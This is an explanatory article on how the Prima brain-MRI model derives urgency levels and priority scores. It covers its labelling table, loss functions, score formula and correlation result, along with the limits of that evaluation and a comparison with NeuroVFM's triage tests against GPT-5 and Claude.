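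The urgency of a haematoma depends on its size, how much it displaces the brain and whether it has changed. Rating all old haematomas lower would not help, since an old one can start to grow again and press on the brain. Some of the relevant information is in other labels, because the 52 include "mass effect", "midline shift" and "brain herniation". A table that used combinations of labels could give a high level to a haematoma with midline shift and a medium level to one without. If the table instead has one level per diagnosis and the most urgent one counts, the haematoma alone makes the exam high, even without a midline shift.

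A treated brain abscess raises a similar problem. Lyu and colleagues describe a patient who recovered after surgeons drained an abscess and antibiotics treated the infection. Prima's raw output for "brain abscess", which is higher when the model predicts the diagnosis more strongly, fell from 5.44 on the first scan to 0.50 on the scan after treatment. By then the abscess was gone and had left a scar of damaged tissue. The labelling procedure can handle this case as long as GPT-4 answers no when it reads a phrase such as "resolved abscess".

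A scan two weeks after the operation would be harder to classify. The abscess would probably still be visible but smaller, and the report might say "abscess, decreased in size". The right answer to GPT-4's question would be yes, so the exam would get the same level as the scan from the day the patient arrived with an untreated infection. An exam showing that the abscess had grown despite the antibiotics would also get that level, though the surgeon would need to know about it at once.

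In another of the study's cases, the same disease went from stable to dangerous. A child born with a spinal defect had a shunt, a tube that drains excess fluid from the brain. An earlier scan showed mildly enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled chambers inside the brain. Later the shunt failed, the child became increasingly confused or drowsy, and a new scan showed much larger ventricles. Prima's raw output for enlarged ventricles rose from 1.11 to 5.50, but the correct label would be yes on both scans, so this diagnosis contributes the same urgency level to a stable check-up and to an emergency.

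The list does make the distinction for some diseases. It has separate entries for low-grade and high-grade gliomas, so when a slow-growing tumour becomes malignant, the label changes and the level can change with it. The distinction is less clear for strokes. The team checked GPT-4 on "acute ischemic stroke", but the list of 52 contains "large vessel stroke" and "lacunar stroke" (a small, deep one), without specifying whether the stroke is new or old. The level would be reasonable if GPT-4 applied these labels only to new strokes, but if it also applied them to old ones, a patient who had a stroke ten years ago could get the same level as one who had a stroke last night.

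### What the training summaries left out

The team left information about change over time out of the shortened reports used to train Prima's encoder. They prompted GPT-3.5 to remove words such as "stable", "progression", "previous" and "improved".

For example, the 73-year-old man's radiologist described his metastasis as stable, with no sign of growth since the last scan. GPT-3.5 first wrote a list of six items, beginning with a "stable metastatic deposit". It then removed the two items about normal findings, and finally removed comparisons and sizes. The first item became a "metastatic deposit", and the cysts in his sinuses were no longer described as "small". A patient with a newly discovered metastasis in the same place could have the same summary.

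The removal did not directly affect the urgency levels, because GPT-4 worked from the radiologists' reports. Those reports included the words "stable" and "decreased in size", but GPT-4 only had to answer whether a disease was present. The removal did affect the encoder, because nothing in the summaries distinguished a stable metastasis from a growing one.

The summaries leave these words out because the encoder receives one exam at a time, without the patient's earlier scans, so it can't detect whether a tumour has grown. If the summaries had kept the word "stable", the encoder would have had to predict it from indirect signs, such as traces of previous surgery, a shortcut that Lyu and colleagues wanted to prevent.

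A single exam can often show a lesion's age, which is different from its change over time. Blood looks different on an MRI after a few weeks than it does on the first day, and the word "chronic" stayed in the man's summary, where it described his small vessel disease, so the encoder may have learned to tell old blood from fresh blood. But if both kinds of subdural haematoma are labelled "high" in the training data, that distinction would not help the urgency classifier predict the label.

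Prima could not have learned from changes between scans, because each set of images comes from a single exam, the summaries omit comparisons, and the urgency levels depend only on which diagnoses are present. A radiologist would normally look at the previous scan before deciding whether a finding warrants a phone call.

### Why the team labelled exams this way

The strongest reason for this method is the number of exams. If a specialist needed five minutes to look at an exam and its report and decide how urgent it was, the 221,147 training exams would take more than 18,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. A second opinion on each would double that. GPT-4 and a table can label all of them, and the team needed the diagnosis labels for Prima's main task anyway, so adding the urgency levels took almost no extra work.

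The method is also consistent, because the table always gives the same level to the same set of diagnoses. Two specialists would often disagree, and one specialist might judge the same exam differently on another day. If a hospital wants to rate small vessel disease as normal instead of medium, it can change one row and recompute every level without rereading any reports. Only the small classifier would need retraining, because the encoder stays frozen.

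Some of the errors may not matter much for a first version. An old haematoma rated as high takes a few minutes of a radiologist's time at an inconvenient time. As long as most new haematomas are also rated high, a classifier trained on these levels could still move many dangerous scans up the queue. It is more serious, but probably rarer, for an urgent exam to count as normal because its finding is not on the list.

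The team could have captured some of the missing information by asking GPT-4 a few more questions. The reports usually state whether a finding is new, stable or worse, so GPT-4 could have extracted that too, and the table could have given a new abscess and a shrinking one different urgency levels. Prima would still have had trouble telling the two apart without earlier scans, but the test would have shown how often this led to a wrong priority.

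The large number of exams justifies automatic labels only for training, because a test needs far fewer exams. Lyu and colleagues checked the summaries by comparing GPT-3.5's versions of 100 reports from the test year with a human expert's. Two or three doctors could have rated the urgency of a similar number of exams, using the earlier scans and the clinical history. That would have shown how often the table's urgency levels match doctors' judgments about which patients cannot wait.

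## How Prima computes a priority score

Once every training exam had an urgency level, the team trained a small classifier to predict that level from the frozen encoder's 10,240 numbers. The classifier has three outputs, one each for normal, medium and high urgency. A hospital needs a single number per exam to sort its worklist, so a last step combines the three outputs into a priority score.

### From 10,240 numbers to three probabilities

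The 10,240 numbers come in ten groups of 1,024 because the last stage of the encoder has ten slots that collect information from all the sequences. No single number stands for anything a doctor would recognise, such as the width of a haematoma, so the classifier has to learn which combinations of numbers go with each urgency level.

It does this in three layers. Each layer calculates weighted sums of its inputs, and after the first two a simple function *f*, for example one that replaces negative sums with zero, allows the network to learn more than a single weighted sum could express:

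*h*₁ = *f*(*W*₁*v* + *b*₁)

*h*₂ = *f*(*W*₂*h*₁ + *b*₂)

*z* = *W*₃*h*₂ + *b*₃

Here *v* is the list of 10,240 numbers, and *z* contains the three raw outputs. Training adjusts the weights *W* and the constants *b*. The raw outputs can be any size, so a formula called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 100%:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose the raw outputs for an exam are 0.2 for normal, 1.1 for medium and 2.3 for high. Their exponentials are 1.22, 3.00 and 9.97, which add up to 14.20. Dividing each by the total gives 8.6% for normal, 21.2% for medium and 70.2% for high.

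During training, the penalty for an exam is the categorical cross-entropy, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gave to the correct level. In the example, the penalty is 0.35 if the correct level is high, 1.55 if it is medium, and 2.45 if it is normal. If the correct level is high, training reduces the penalty by raising the output for high in proportion to how far its probability falls short of 100% (100% − 70.2% = 29.8%) and lowering the other two outputs in proportion to their probabilities. For the one-year test, the team used the version of the classifier that did best on a separate set of validation exams.

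Lyu and colleagues used the same three-layer design for the 52 diagnoses but a different penalty, because an exam can have several diagnoses but only one urgency level. The diagnosis classifier makes 52 separate yes-or-no predictions, and the rarer a diagnosis is, the more its positive exams count. Only 335 of the 221,147 training exams showed a Dandy-Walker malformation, a developmental defect of the cerebellum, so each of them counted about 659 times as much as a negative one. Without this weighting, a classifier could get a very low penalty by always predicting "no". The three urgency levels are much more evenly distributed, and the team describes an ordinary cross-entropy penalty for them.

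Instead of using an urgency classifier, the team could have looked up Prima's predicted diagnoses in the table that assigns the levels. A doctor could then have seen which diagnosis made an exam urgent, but each of the 52 diagnoses would have needed a cut-off, and one false alarm could have moved an exam to the top level. The direct classifier also works better when the diagnosis is unclear. If a lesion is equally likely to be an abscess or a malignant tumour, and both are rated high in the table, the classifier can give "high" a probability near 100% even though neither diagnosis exceeds 50%.

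### The order of the levels

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct level, so it ignores the fact that medium lies between normal and high. Suppose two exams both show a fresh subdural haematoma and have the level "high", and the classifier gets both wrong:

| Exam | Normal | Medium | High | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 10% | 20% | 1.61 |
| Second | 10% | 70% | 20% | 1.61 |

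The penalty is the same because "high" has a probability of 20% in both cases. But if the hospital sorts its worklist by the most likely level, the second patient waits behind the high exams, while the first also waits behind every medium exam.

Cross-entropy ignores the order of the classes, but this matters less if the probabilities are accurate. Consider a large group of exams for which the encoder produces nearly the same output, of which 10% are normal, 70% medium and 20% high. The average cross-entropy over the group is lowest, at 0.80, when the classifier gives exactly these percentages. If it swapped the first two, the average would rise to 1.97, because it would give the correct class a probability of only 10% on all the medium exams. The penalty therefore leads to the right probabilities without using the order, which a formula can take into account later when it turns the probabilities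 into a score.

But a classifier trained on a limited number of exams never gets all its probabilities right. Cross-entropy does not make its mistakes more likely to fall on the neighbouring level, where they would be safer for a triage tool.

### Two penalties that use the order

Lyu and colleagues therefore tried two other training methods. One, which they call "binary-ordinal", comes from a 2008 paper by Cheng, Wang and Pollastri, *A neural network approach to ordinal regression*. It replaces the choice among three levels with two yes-or-no questions: is the exam above normal, and is it above medium? The correct answers are no and no for a normal exam, yes and no for a medium one, and yes and yes for a high one. The total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the two answers.

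Suppose the network gives an exam labeled high only a 10% probability of being above medium. If it also gives a 10% probability that the exam is above normal, it has in effect classified the exam as normal, and the penalty is 2.3 + 2.3 = 4.6. If it instead gives a 90% probability that the exam is above normal, it has in effect classified the exam as medium, and the penalty is 2.3 + 0.1 = 2.4. The penalty is therefore almost twice as large when the network is wrong by two levels as when it is wrong by one. A weakness of this method is that the two probabilities can contradict each other. The network could give a 60% probability that an exam is above medium but only a 40% probability that it is above normal, even though every exam above medium is also above normal.

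The other method is ordinal metric learning. Metric learning trains a network to place similar examples close together and different ones far apart. In an ordinal version, the distance should also reflect how many levels separate two examples, so a normal exam should end up farther from a high one than from a medium one.

For this method, Lyu and colleagues cite the lab's earlier work on FastGlioma. The lab's GitHub page, MLiNS Laboratory, describes FastGlioma as a model for detecting tumour infiltration during surgery. Infiltration suits an ordered scale because tissue can contain more or less tumour.

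Of the three methods, cross-entropy gave the best results overall. Lyu and colleagues don't explain why, but one reason may be that the urgency levels they defined are not degrees of a single quantity. The study's example of a medium exam shows small vessel disease, which is not a mild form of the haematoma in its high example, so there is no reason to expect the images of a medium exam to look halfway between normal and high. A method that places all exams along a single line could therefore discard useful differences. The large number of training exams also helps cross-entropy, because it makes the predicted probabilities more accurate and leaves less for an order-aware penalty to improve.

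The method that performed best overall is not necessarily the one a hospital should want, because a classifier with slightly more total mistakes could be safer if it labeled fewer high-priority exams as normal. The team compared the methods using confusion matrices, which count how often the classifier predicted each level for exams of each true level. If they chose the winner on the same exams they used for the final test, its results would look slightly better than they should, but the effect would be very small with only three candidates and more than 29,000 exams.

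### From three probabilities to one score

Lyu and colleagues call the final numbers "normalized priority scores" but do not state in the preprints how they calculated them from the three outputs. The team has made the code for training and running Prima public, so a hospital that wanted to rely on the scores could check. A simple possibility, which serves only as an illustration and may not be the team's rule, is a weighted average in which normal counts as 0, medium as 0.5 and high as 1:

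*S* = 0 · *p*(normal) + 0.5 · *p*(medium) + 1 · *p*(high)

The exam with probabilities of 8.6%, 21.2% and 70.2% would then get 0.5 × 0.212 + 0.702, or about 0.81. Scores range from 0 for an exam that is certainly normal to 1 for one that is certainly high.

The advantage of a score over the most likely level is that it can rank exams within a level. Michigan's test year had about 81 exams a day, of which about 20 had the level "high". If the classifier only sorted exams into three groups, those 20 would still need some other order, such as time of arrival. A score also makes use of a suspicion that is too weak to change the most likely level. Exam B in this invented example is one:

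| Exam | Normal | Medium | High | Most likely level | Score if medium = 0.5 | Score if medium = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 90% | 5% | Medium | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| B | 60% | 5% | 35% | Normal | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| C | 97% | 2% | 1% | Normal | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Ranking exams by their most likely level would treat exam B as normal and tie it with exam C for last place, although B has a one-in-three chance of being high. Both scores rank B well ahead of C, but they order A and B differently. Exam A, which is almost certainly medium, comes first when medium counts for 0.5, but B comes first when medium counts for 0.1. The order switches at about 0.35.

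So the value for medium is a medical decision, even if a programmer chose 0.5 because it lies in the middle. Ideally it would be the harm a delay does to a typical medium patient, divided by the harm the same delay does to a typical high patient. If most medium exams show something like small vessel disease, the right value is close to zero, and the score is little more than the probability of "high". A hospital with access to the three probabilities could change this value without retraining the model.

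Keeping only the score would lose information. Medium urgency counts as 0.5, so an exam that is certainly medium gets the same score as one with equal chances of being normal or high. A radiologist can safely leave the first exam for later but should look at the second soon, because a glance may be enough to rule out an emergency.

The word "normalized" might also mean that the team rescaled the scores so that the lowest in the test year became 0 and the highest 1. Rescaling would keep the exams in the same order but change what a particular score means, which matters to a hospital that wants an alert for every score above, say, 0.8. Under either reading, a score of 0.8 does not mean that the patient has an 80% chance of an emergency, or that the exam is twice as urgent as one that scored 0.4.

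A weighted average also relies on the probabilities being realistic. Lyu and colleagues found that Prima's confidence in its diagnoses matched its accuracy well, but they do not report checking this for urgency. Neural networks are often overconfident, which exaggerates the probability of the most likely level. With three levels, this can change the order of two exams.

### What the score is based on

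The urgency classifier receives only the encoder's output, so the score can reflect only the encoder's input, which is mostly image data. Before an exam reaches the encoder, a program resizes every image to 256 by 256 points and makes the slices at least 4 millimetres thick. This could make very small lesions faint or erase them.

Besides the images and the sequence names, the encoder receives the name of the exam, such as "MRI BRAIN WITH AND WITHOUT CONTRAST". This name can hint at what the referring doctor suspected, since Michigan has separate exams for the pituitary gland and for epilepsy, for example. The hint probably has little influence on the score. Without the sequence names, Prima's mean AUROC for the diagnoses fell only from 90.1% to 89.9%, and without the exam's name it fell to 89.3%. The team does not report the same comparison for urgency.

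The images contain some information about the patient that nobody entered. A separate network could estimate patients' ages from the encoder's numbers with an average error of 5.6 years. The urgency classifier could therefore take age into account to some extent without receiving a date of birth.

If the encoder misses something, the urgency classifier can't recover it. Lyu and colleagues describe a patient with bleeding around the brain in whom Prima recognised the blood on a T1-weighted sequence with contrast but had trouble with it on a T2\* sequence, where fresh blood is dark. In another patient, with a severe head injury, it located areas of poor blood supply inaccurately because the scanner had stored two kinds of diffusion images alternately in a single sequence. The team ran these examples on one sequence at a time, so the full exam might still have received a high score. But the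 encoder also accepts exams with missing sequences, and the score doesn't indicate when one is missing, such as the diffusion-weighted images a radiologist would need to see a new stroke.

The announcement and the main text of the December preprint can give the impression that the score also takes the patient's history into account. In the announcement, Fromson writes that the researchers put patients' clinical histories and the reasons for their scans into the model, and quotes Harake as saying that combining history and images improves performance on many kinds of prediction, but does not specify which predictions used the history. The preprint's main text is no clearer, since it describes the clinical context as part of the information Prima combines into its representation of an exam.

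The methods section of the same preprint specifies the inputs for diagnosis and urgency. For diagnosis, the language model GPT-4o-mini extracted the history and the reason for the scan, and another OpenAI model turned them into 1,536 numbers. The team appended these to the encoder's 10,240 and trained a new diagnosis classifier on all 11,776. For urgency, Prima uses only the encoder's output. Lyu and colleagues also say Prima should be able to triage from the MRI exams alone.

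The February preprint supports this reading. In it, Lyu and colleagues did not describe using the history for any prediction, and they reported the same agreement between scores and urgency levels as in December, with the same confidence interval. If they had added the history to the urgency classifier between February and December, the figure would almost certainly have changed. The University of Michigan's licensing page, *Analyzing Clinical Neuroimaging Data using Artificial Intelligence*, also describes full MRI exams as the input and does not mention the history.

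The diagnosis classifier's version of the history would not work for triage, because GPT-4o-mini took it from the radiologist's report, which does not exist while the exam is still waiting in the worklist. A hospital would have to use the doctor's original request for the scan or notes in the patient's record, and these may be shorter or less accurate than what the radiologist writes after seeing the images.

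Adding the history would also help little under the current urgency levels. The table rates even a known, shrinking haematoma as high urgency, so training would penalise the classifier for rating such an exam lower when the request describes it as a planned check.

Leaving out the history may also help the patients with most to gain from computer triage, those whose doctors suspect nothing serious, such as an outpatient with headaches and a slow bleed. A classifier that had learned to associate "headaches for several weeks" with normal scans might give that patient a lower score than the images justify. A score based on images alone can differ from the referring doctor's judgment, and a hospital could still combine it with the urgency marked on the request, using a separate rule that its doctors can inspect.

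### Computing time

Prima takes less than three seconds to process a single exam. When the team processed the whole test year in one run, it handled more than 6.5 exams per second, or about 0.15 seconds each. They used one Nvidia L40S server graphics processor and eight CPU cores. Large runs are usually more efficient than single exams, and the team may also have prepared some of the data beforehand.

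Even at three seconds each, Prima would process Michigan's 81 exams a day in about four minutes. The encoder processes each exam only once, because the classifiers for diagnosis, urgency and referral all use the same 10,240 numbers it produces. Each classifier has three layers and takes almost no time to run. A hospital would also have to fetch more than 1,000 images per exam from its archive and resize them, which could take longer than the prediction.

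Since the encoder accepts any combination of sequences, a hospital could in principle calculate a first score while the patient is still in the scanner and update it as each sequence finishes. Staff could then ask an outpatient with a high score to wait until a radiologist has looked at the images. Lyu and colleagues did not test Prima's urgency scores on unfinished exams, but they did test its diagnoses with some sequences removed. Large vessel stroke was among the diagnoses whose AUROC fell most when the T2-weighted and FLAIR images were missing. A low score early in the scan would therefore be weak evidence that a patient does not need urgent treatment.

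## How closely the scores matched the assigned levels

Prima's priority scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.70) with the urgency levels of the test exams, so exams with a higher level tended to get a higher score. Lyu and colleagues call this a strong correlation. It is the only urgency result they state as a number in the text, and it does not show how many urgent exams Prima would have missed or how many of its high scores would have been false alarms.

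### What the correlation measures

A Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. The levels first have to become numbers, for example 0 for normal, 1 for medium and 2 for high. If *x*ᵢ is the score of exam *i*, *y*ᵢ is its level, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages over all exams, the correlation is

*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² · Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²]

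An exam increases the sum in the numerator when its score and level are both above average or both below average. The correlation is 1 if all the points lie on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relation. Stretching or shifting the scores doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't matter here whether the team rescaled them.

The correlation of 0.69 means that the scores account for about 48% of the variance in the levels (0.69 squared is 0.48). Guessing the average level, 0.84, for every exam would give a typical error (the root mean square) of 0.80 of a level. Using Prima's scores and the best-fitting straight line to predict the levels reduces that error to 0.58 of a level.

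Some of the unexplained variance arises because the score is continuous but there are only three levels. Even a score that ranked every exam correctly would have a correlation of only 0.93 with these levels if it spread the exams evenly between 0 and 1. This probably explains only a small part of the gap between 0.69 and 1. The rest comes from Prima's mistakes and incorrectly assigned levels.

The confidence interval is narrow because the test was large. The usual method, from the statistician Ronald Fisher, converts the correlation into

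*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)]

then adds and subtracts 1.96/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of exams, and converts both results back. For a correlation of 0.69 and 29,435 exams, this gives 0.684 to 0.696, which matches the published interval after rounding. With only 300 exams, the interval would run from 0.63 to 0.75, although Prima would be exactly as accurate. The interval only allows for chance in which exams happened to fall in the test year. It does not allow for errors in the levels or for differences between Michigan and other hospitals. The study's *p*-value, below 0.001, adds even less, because with this many exams a correlation of 0.02 would reach it too.

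### Which mistakes the correlation hides

A tool can have a high correlation without being much use for triage. One that scored every normal exam 0 and every other exam 1 could not distinguish a fresh haematoma from small vessel disease, but with Michigan's mix of levels its correlation would be 0.88. A tool that scored all the high-urgency exams 1 and the rest 0 would move the right exams to the front of the queue, yet its correlation would be lower, at 0.84. So a correlation of 0.69 could come mostly from separating normal scans from abnormal ones, which earlier software already did to some extent.

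In the caption to their confusion matrices, Lyu and colleagues report that Prima's classifier confused normal and high exams least often, which they consider the most important result for triage. This is reassuring, because a high exam rated normal would go to the end of the queue. But this finding only compares that mistake with the others. The test year had 7,400 high exams, so each 1% that Prima rated normal would mean 74 patients a year.

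Mistakes between medium and high also matter, and they can vary a lot without changing the correlation. The table shows results for two invented classifiers, each tested on 1,000 exams with roughly Michigan's mix of levels. Each cell gives the number of exams rated normal, medium and high, in that order.

| True level | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (410 exams) | 300 / 80 / 30 | 320 / 85 / 5 |
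| Medium (340 exams) | 70 / 170 / 100 | 75 / 245 / 20 |
| High (250 exams) | 10 / 30 / 210 | 10 / 120 / 120 |

If the ratings are scored as 0, 1 and 2, those from both classifiers have a correlation of 0.69 with the true levels. Both classifiers confuse normal and high less often than any other pair of levels, and both rate 10 of the 250 high exams as normal. But A correctly rates 210 of the high exams, a sensitivity of 84%, while B correctly rates only 120, or 48%. B raises fewer false alarms, since 83% of the exams it rates high are high, compared with 62% for A. A hospital that wanted to find as many dangerous scans as possible would choose A, while one that wanted to call a surgeon about every high rating might prefer B.

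The team's own matrix provides the same kind of information about Prima when a rule assigns each exam its most likely level. Lyu and colleagues do not discuss the resulting sensitivity in the text.

### What a hospital would need to know

To choose a threshold for reading exams early, a hospital that sorts its worklist by score would need to know the sensitivity for high-urgency exams at several thresholds and the share of all exams above each one. A threshold that caught 95% of the high-urgency exams would be of little use if it also put 60% of the worklist in the urgent group. The AUROC for high-urgency exams against all others would have summarised this trade-off in one number. The team reported AUROCs for the diagnoses and referral recommendations, but only the correlation for urgency.

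The positive predictive value depends on how common urgent exams are, so a hospital cannot simply adopt the figure from Michigan. The formula is

PPV = *s* · *q* / [*s* · *q* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*)]

where *s* is the sensitivity, *t* is the specificity (the share of non-urgent exams that the tool correctly leaves unflagged) and *q* is the share of exams that are urgent. Assume a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, which are not measured values for Prima. If 250 of 1,000 exams are urgent, as in Michigan's test year, the tool flags 200 of them and 75 of the other 750. The positive predictive value is 200/275, or 73%. In an outpatient clinic where only 50 of 1,000 exams are urgent, the same tool flags 40 of them and 95 of the other 950, so the positive predictive value falls to 30%.

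Whether 30% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the exam only moves up the worklist, a false alarm means a radiologist reads a harmless scan earlier than necessary. The university also has a more demanding use in mind. According to Fromson, Hollon says Prima can automatically alert providers when a condition needs immediate attention. In this example, a clinic with 81 exams a day, as many as Michigan has, would get about 11 alerts daily, and only about 3 would be real. Doctors who get mostly false alarms may stop responding quickly.

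One advantage of the low prevalence is that an exam without a flag is less likely to be urgent. In the clinic, 10 of the 865 unflagged exams are urgent, or 1.2%. With Michigan's mix of exams, 50 of 725 are urgent, or 6.9%.

The study also doesn't compare Prima's ranking with radiologists' rankings. Researchers could ask several radiologists to put the same 50 exams in the order they should be read, then check whether Prima's order agrees with theirs about as well as they agree with one another. Perfect agreement would be an unrealistic standard, since the two Dutch radiologists who sorted reports by urgency often disagreed. A hospital would also want to know whether the score adds anything to the urgency that the referring doctor marked on the request. A tool that mainly found strokes in patients whose doctors had already asked for an immediate reading would have good sensitivity but save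 little time.

It is also unclear whether the urgency scores are equally good for all patients. Lyu and colleagues compared Prima's diagnoses across groups by sex, age, race, insurance, scanner manufacturer and home region, and the mean AUROC was between 90% and 92% in every group. They do not report the same comparison for urgency. They also tested some diagnoses, but not the urgency scores, on exams from outside Michigan's archive.

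### The 97.5% figure

In the university's announcement, Fromson gives "up to 97.5% accuracy" as the figure for detecting neurological conditions. The same sentence later mentions urgency without a separate figure, so a reader could easily mistake 97.5% for the accuracy of Prima's urgency predictions.

The figure probably comes from the sensitivity for gliomas in BraTS 2021, a public collection of brain tumour scans. It does not match the mean AUROC or the highest AUROC for a single diagnosis, which is 99.7% in the December preprint and 98.5% in Lyu and colleagues' February version.

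This figure does not count false alarms, so a program that labeled every scan "glioma" would score 100%. It also measures detection of glioma, for which doctors usually have days to plan treatment.

The same test produced lower figures for other diseases:

| Public collection | Diagnosis | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| BraTS 2021 | Glioma | 97.5% |
| Acute stroke dataset | Large vessel stroke | 89.8% |
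| NYUMets | Brain metastasis | 88.3% |
| UCSF-BMSR | Brain metastasis | 81.7% |

The stroke result is the most relevant to triage, and Prima missed about one stroke in ten. The two results for metastases differ by more than six percentage points. The UCSF patients were having radiosurgery, a precisely aimed form of radiation often used for small metastases, so their tumours may have been harder to see. Sensitivity can vary this much depending on which patients a hospital treats.

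### Bleeding, stroke, infection and injury

Prima was somewhat worse at recognising the kinds of disease that most often need a quick response. Lyu and colleagues grouped the 52 diagnoses into 15 categories and averaged the AUROCs within each. These are some of the results, based on the images alone:

| Category | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Infection | 85.0% |
| Injury | 86.6% |
| Bleeding | 87.7% |
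| Reduced blood supply, including strokes | 88.5% |
| *All 52 diagnoses* | *90.1%* |
| Adult tumours | 92.3% |
| Inflammation | 95.2% |
| Developmental disorders | 96.7% |

All four categories at the top are below the overall mean. Prima ranks about 15% of exam pairs wrongly for infections, compared with about 3% for developmental disorders. The average over 52 diagnoses therefore slightly overstates how well Prima recognises emergencies.

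The categories are an imperfect measure of emergencies, though. The reduced blood supply category includes small vessel disease as well as strokes, and subdural haematomas are grouped with injuries instead of bleeding. The infection category has only two diagnoses. Errors in the labels, which may be more common for strokes, also lower the AUROC.

Prima may score urgency well even for a diagnosis with a low AUROC. If it mistakes an abscess for a malignant tumour, the scan may still get a high urgency score, but if it mistakes the abscess for a harmless cyst, the score could be too low. The averages don't show which mistake is more common, which is a reason to check the urgency scores separately for each type of emergency. A single correlation over the whole year could hide poor urgency scores for infections, because there are far fewer infections than tumours or normal scans.

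### Images that Prima misread

Lyu and colleagues illustrate Prima's limitations with four patients. They also used a method called LIME to find out which parts of a scan influenced a prediction. LIME removes random sets of blocks from a sequence, 3,000 times in this study, and uses the changes in the output to estimate how much each block contributed. In the BraTS glioma scans, the three most influential blocks included one in the tumour in 98% of cases, compared with 28% for blocks chosen at random.

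The failure most relevant to triage is Prima's trouble with dark blood on a T2\* sequence, which radiologists use specifically to look for blood. Lyu and colleagues note that computer vision systems are known to have trouble with dark objects.

In the patient with the severe head injury, the scanner had stored diffusion-weighted images alternately with ADC maps, which are calculated from those images and help radiologists confirm a new stroke. A new stroke is usually bright on the diffusion-weighted image and dark on the ADC map. Cutting such a sequence into blocks several slices thick mixes the two kinds of image, and Prima located the damaged areas poorly. The patient also had several haemorrhages, which made the scan harder to interpret. A hospital could probably prevent much of this problem by separating the diffusion-weighted images from the ADC maps before they reach the model.

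The other two patients had conditions that are rarely urgent. Prima found a benign tumour of the balance nerve on an ordinary contrast-enhanced sequence but missed it on a specialised view of the inner ear, which was uncommon in the training data and showed little contrast between the tumour and the brain. It also recognised a cyst near the pituitary gland on images of the whole head but had trouble when the images covered only part of it. The team suspects that the encoder's position information is the cause, because it gives a block's place in the image and not in the anatomy. If so, Prima could also have trouble with urgent findings on narrow views.

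Four selected examples can't show how common such failures are. The team could measure their effect on triage by comparing the priority scores for exams with bleeding, with and without the T2\* sequence. If the scores barely changed, the other sequences would be making up for the weakness.

### NeuroVFM's triage tests

The same laboratory tested triage more directly with its next model, NeuroVFM (Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues, 2026, *Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models*). They trained it on CT scans as well as MRI. Its encoder learned by predicting the hidden parts of a scan from the visible ones, without radiology reports.

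On 74 MRI diagnoses, NeuroVFM's mean AUROC was 92.5%, 3.9 points higher than Prima's when both encoders used the same kind of classifier. This test used the same year of exams as Prima's test, and about 35% of the MRI patients also had exams in the training data. When Kondepudi and colleagues removed these patients, the results and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Repeat patients are therefore less likely to have inflated Prima's results much, but nobody has reported the same check for its urgency scores.

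For NeuroVFM's triage tests, the team connected its encoder to Qwen3-14B, an open language model, and trained the combination to list the findings in each exam. A separate language model then judged the urgency from this list and the reason for the scan, so NeuroVFM does not compute a priority score. Doctors can more easily see why an exam is urgent because they can read the finding that led to the decision.

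The balanced test used 300 exams that neuroimaging experts selected by hand, split equally between CT and MRI scans and among unremarkable, routine and urgent cases. The experts also checked the reference levels, whereas Prima's levels came from a table. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote their own lists of findings from the same exams. The language models that judged urgency were right more than 96% of the time when given the radiologists' findings, so most of the differences between the systems came from how well they read the images.

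NeuroVFM chose the right level 11.0 percentage points more often than GPT-5 (95% interval 5.7 to 16.2) and 20.3 points more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (14.3 to 26.2). Its lead in detecting urgent findings was 10.5 points over GPT-5 and 21.9 over Claude. One of the laboratory's experts, who did not know which system had written each list, found errors in the key findings in about 10% of NeuroVFM's lists and 20% of GPT-5's.

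The general-purpose models could only take flat images, so the team gave them every other slice, reduced to 224 by 224 pixels. GPT-5 received at most 15 sequences per exam and Claude only four. Raising the number of sequences from five to 15 improved the results only slightly, which suggests that the limit on sequences was not the main reason for the gap in performance. The earlier preprint, *Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models*, reports that NeuroVFM and GPT-5 both did better when given the reason for the scan. NeuroVFM also consistently rated unremarkable scans correctly even when that reason was alarming, such as "worst headache of life".

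The one-week test is closer to a hospital's daily work. From 18 to 25 January 2026, the team ran NeuroVFM and GPT-5 on all 1,155 head and neck exams in the Michigan system. (The paper lists 601 MRI and 544 CT exams, which is ten fewer in total.) The test was prospective but silent: the models processed new exams as they came in, and nobody used the results for patient care.

GPT-5 in its reasoning mode first screened each generated list against a set of critical findings from the American Society of Neuroradiology. Doctors then read the flagged lists, without knowing which model had written them, and decided whether each case was urgent. Two doctors judged independently and a third settled their disagreements. All three are co-authors. The reference levels came from the radiologists' actual reports, which went through the same screening and review. By this standard, 155 of the 1,155 exams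 were urgent. These are the results for NeuroVFM:

| Reference level | Flagged, doctors chose urgent | Flagged, doctors chose non-urgent | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 134 | 0 | 21 | 155 |
| Non-urgent | 13 | 40 | 947 | 1,000 |

The sensitivity was 86.5% (95% interval 81.0% to 91.6%). In all 21 missed cases, NeuroVFM's list omitted the critical finding, so the doctors could not have caught the mistake. The specificity was 98.7%, and the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the two, was 92.6%. GPT-5's balanced accuracy was 71.2%, and it missed almost four times as many critical findings. Kondepudi and colleagues conclude that NeuroVFM's sensitivity leaves room for improvement if it is to screen exams on its own.

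The table also gives the positive predictive value, which is missing for Prima. Of the 147 exams that the doctors called urgent, 134 were urgent (91%). Without the doctors, the value would have been 134 of the 187 flagged exams (72%). The 92.6% is therefore the combined result of NeuroVFM, GPT-5 and a panel of doctors. A hospital that let the software reorder the worklist by itself should expect the same 21 missed cases, but 53 false alarms instead of 13.

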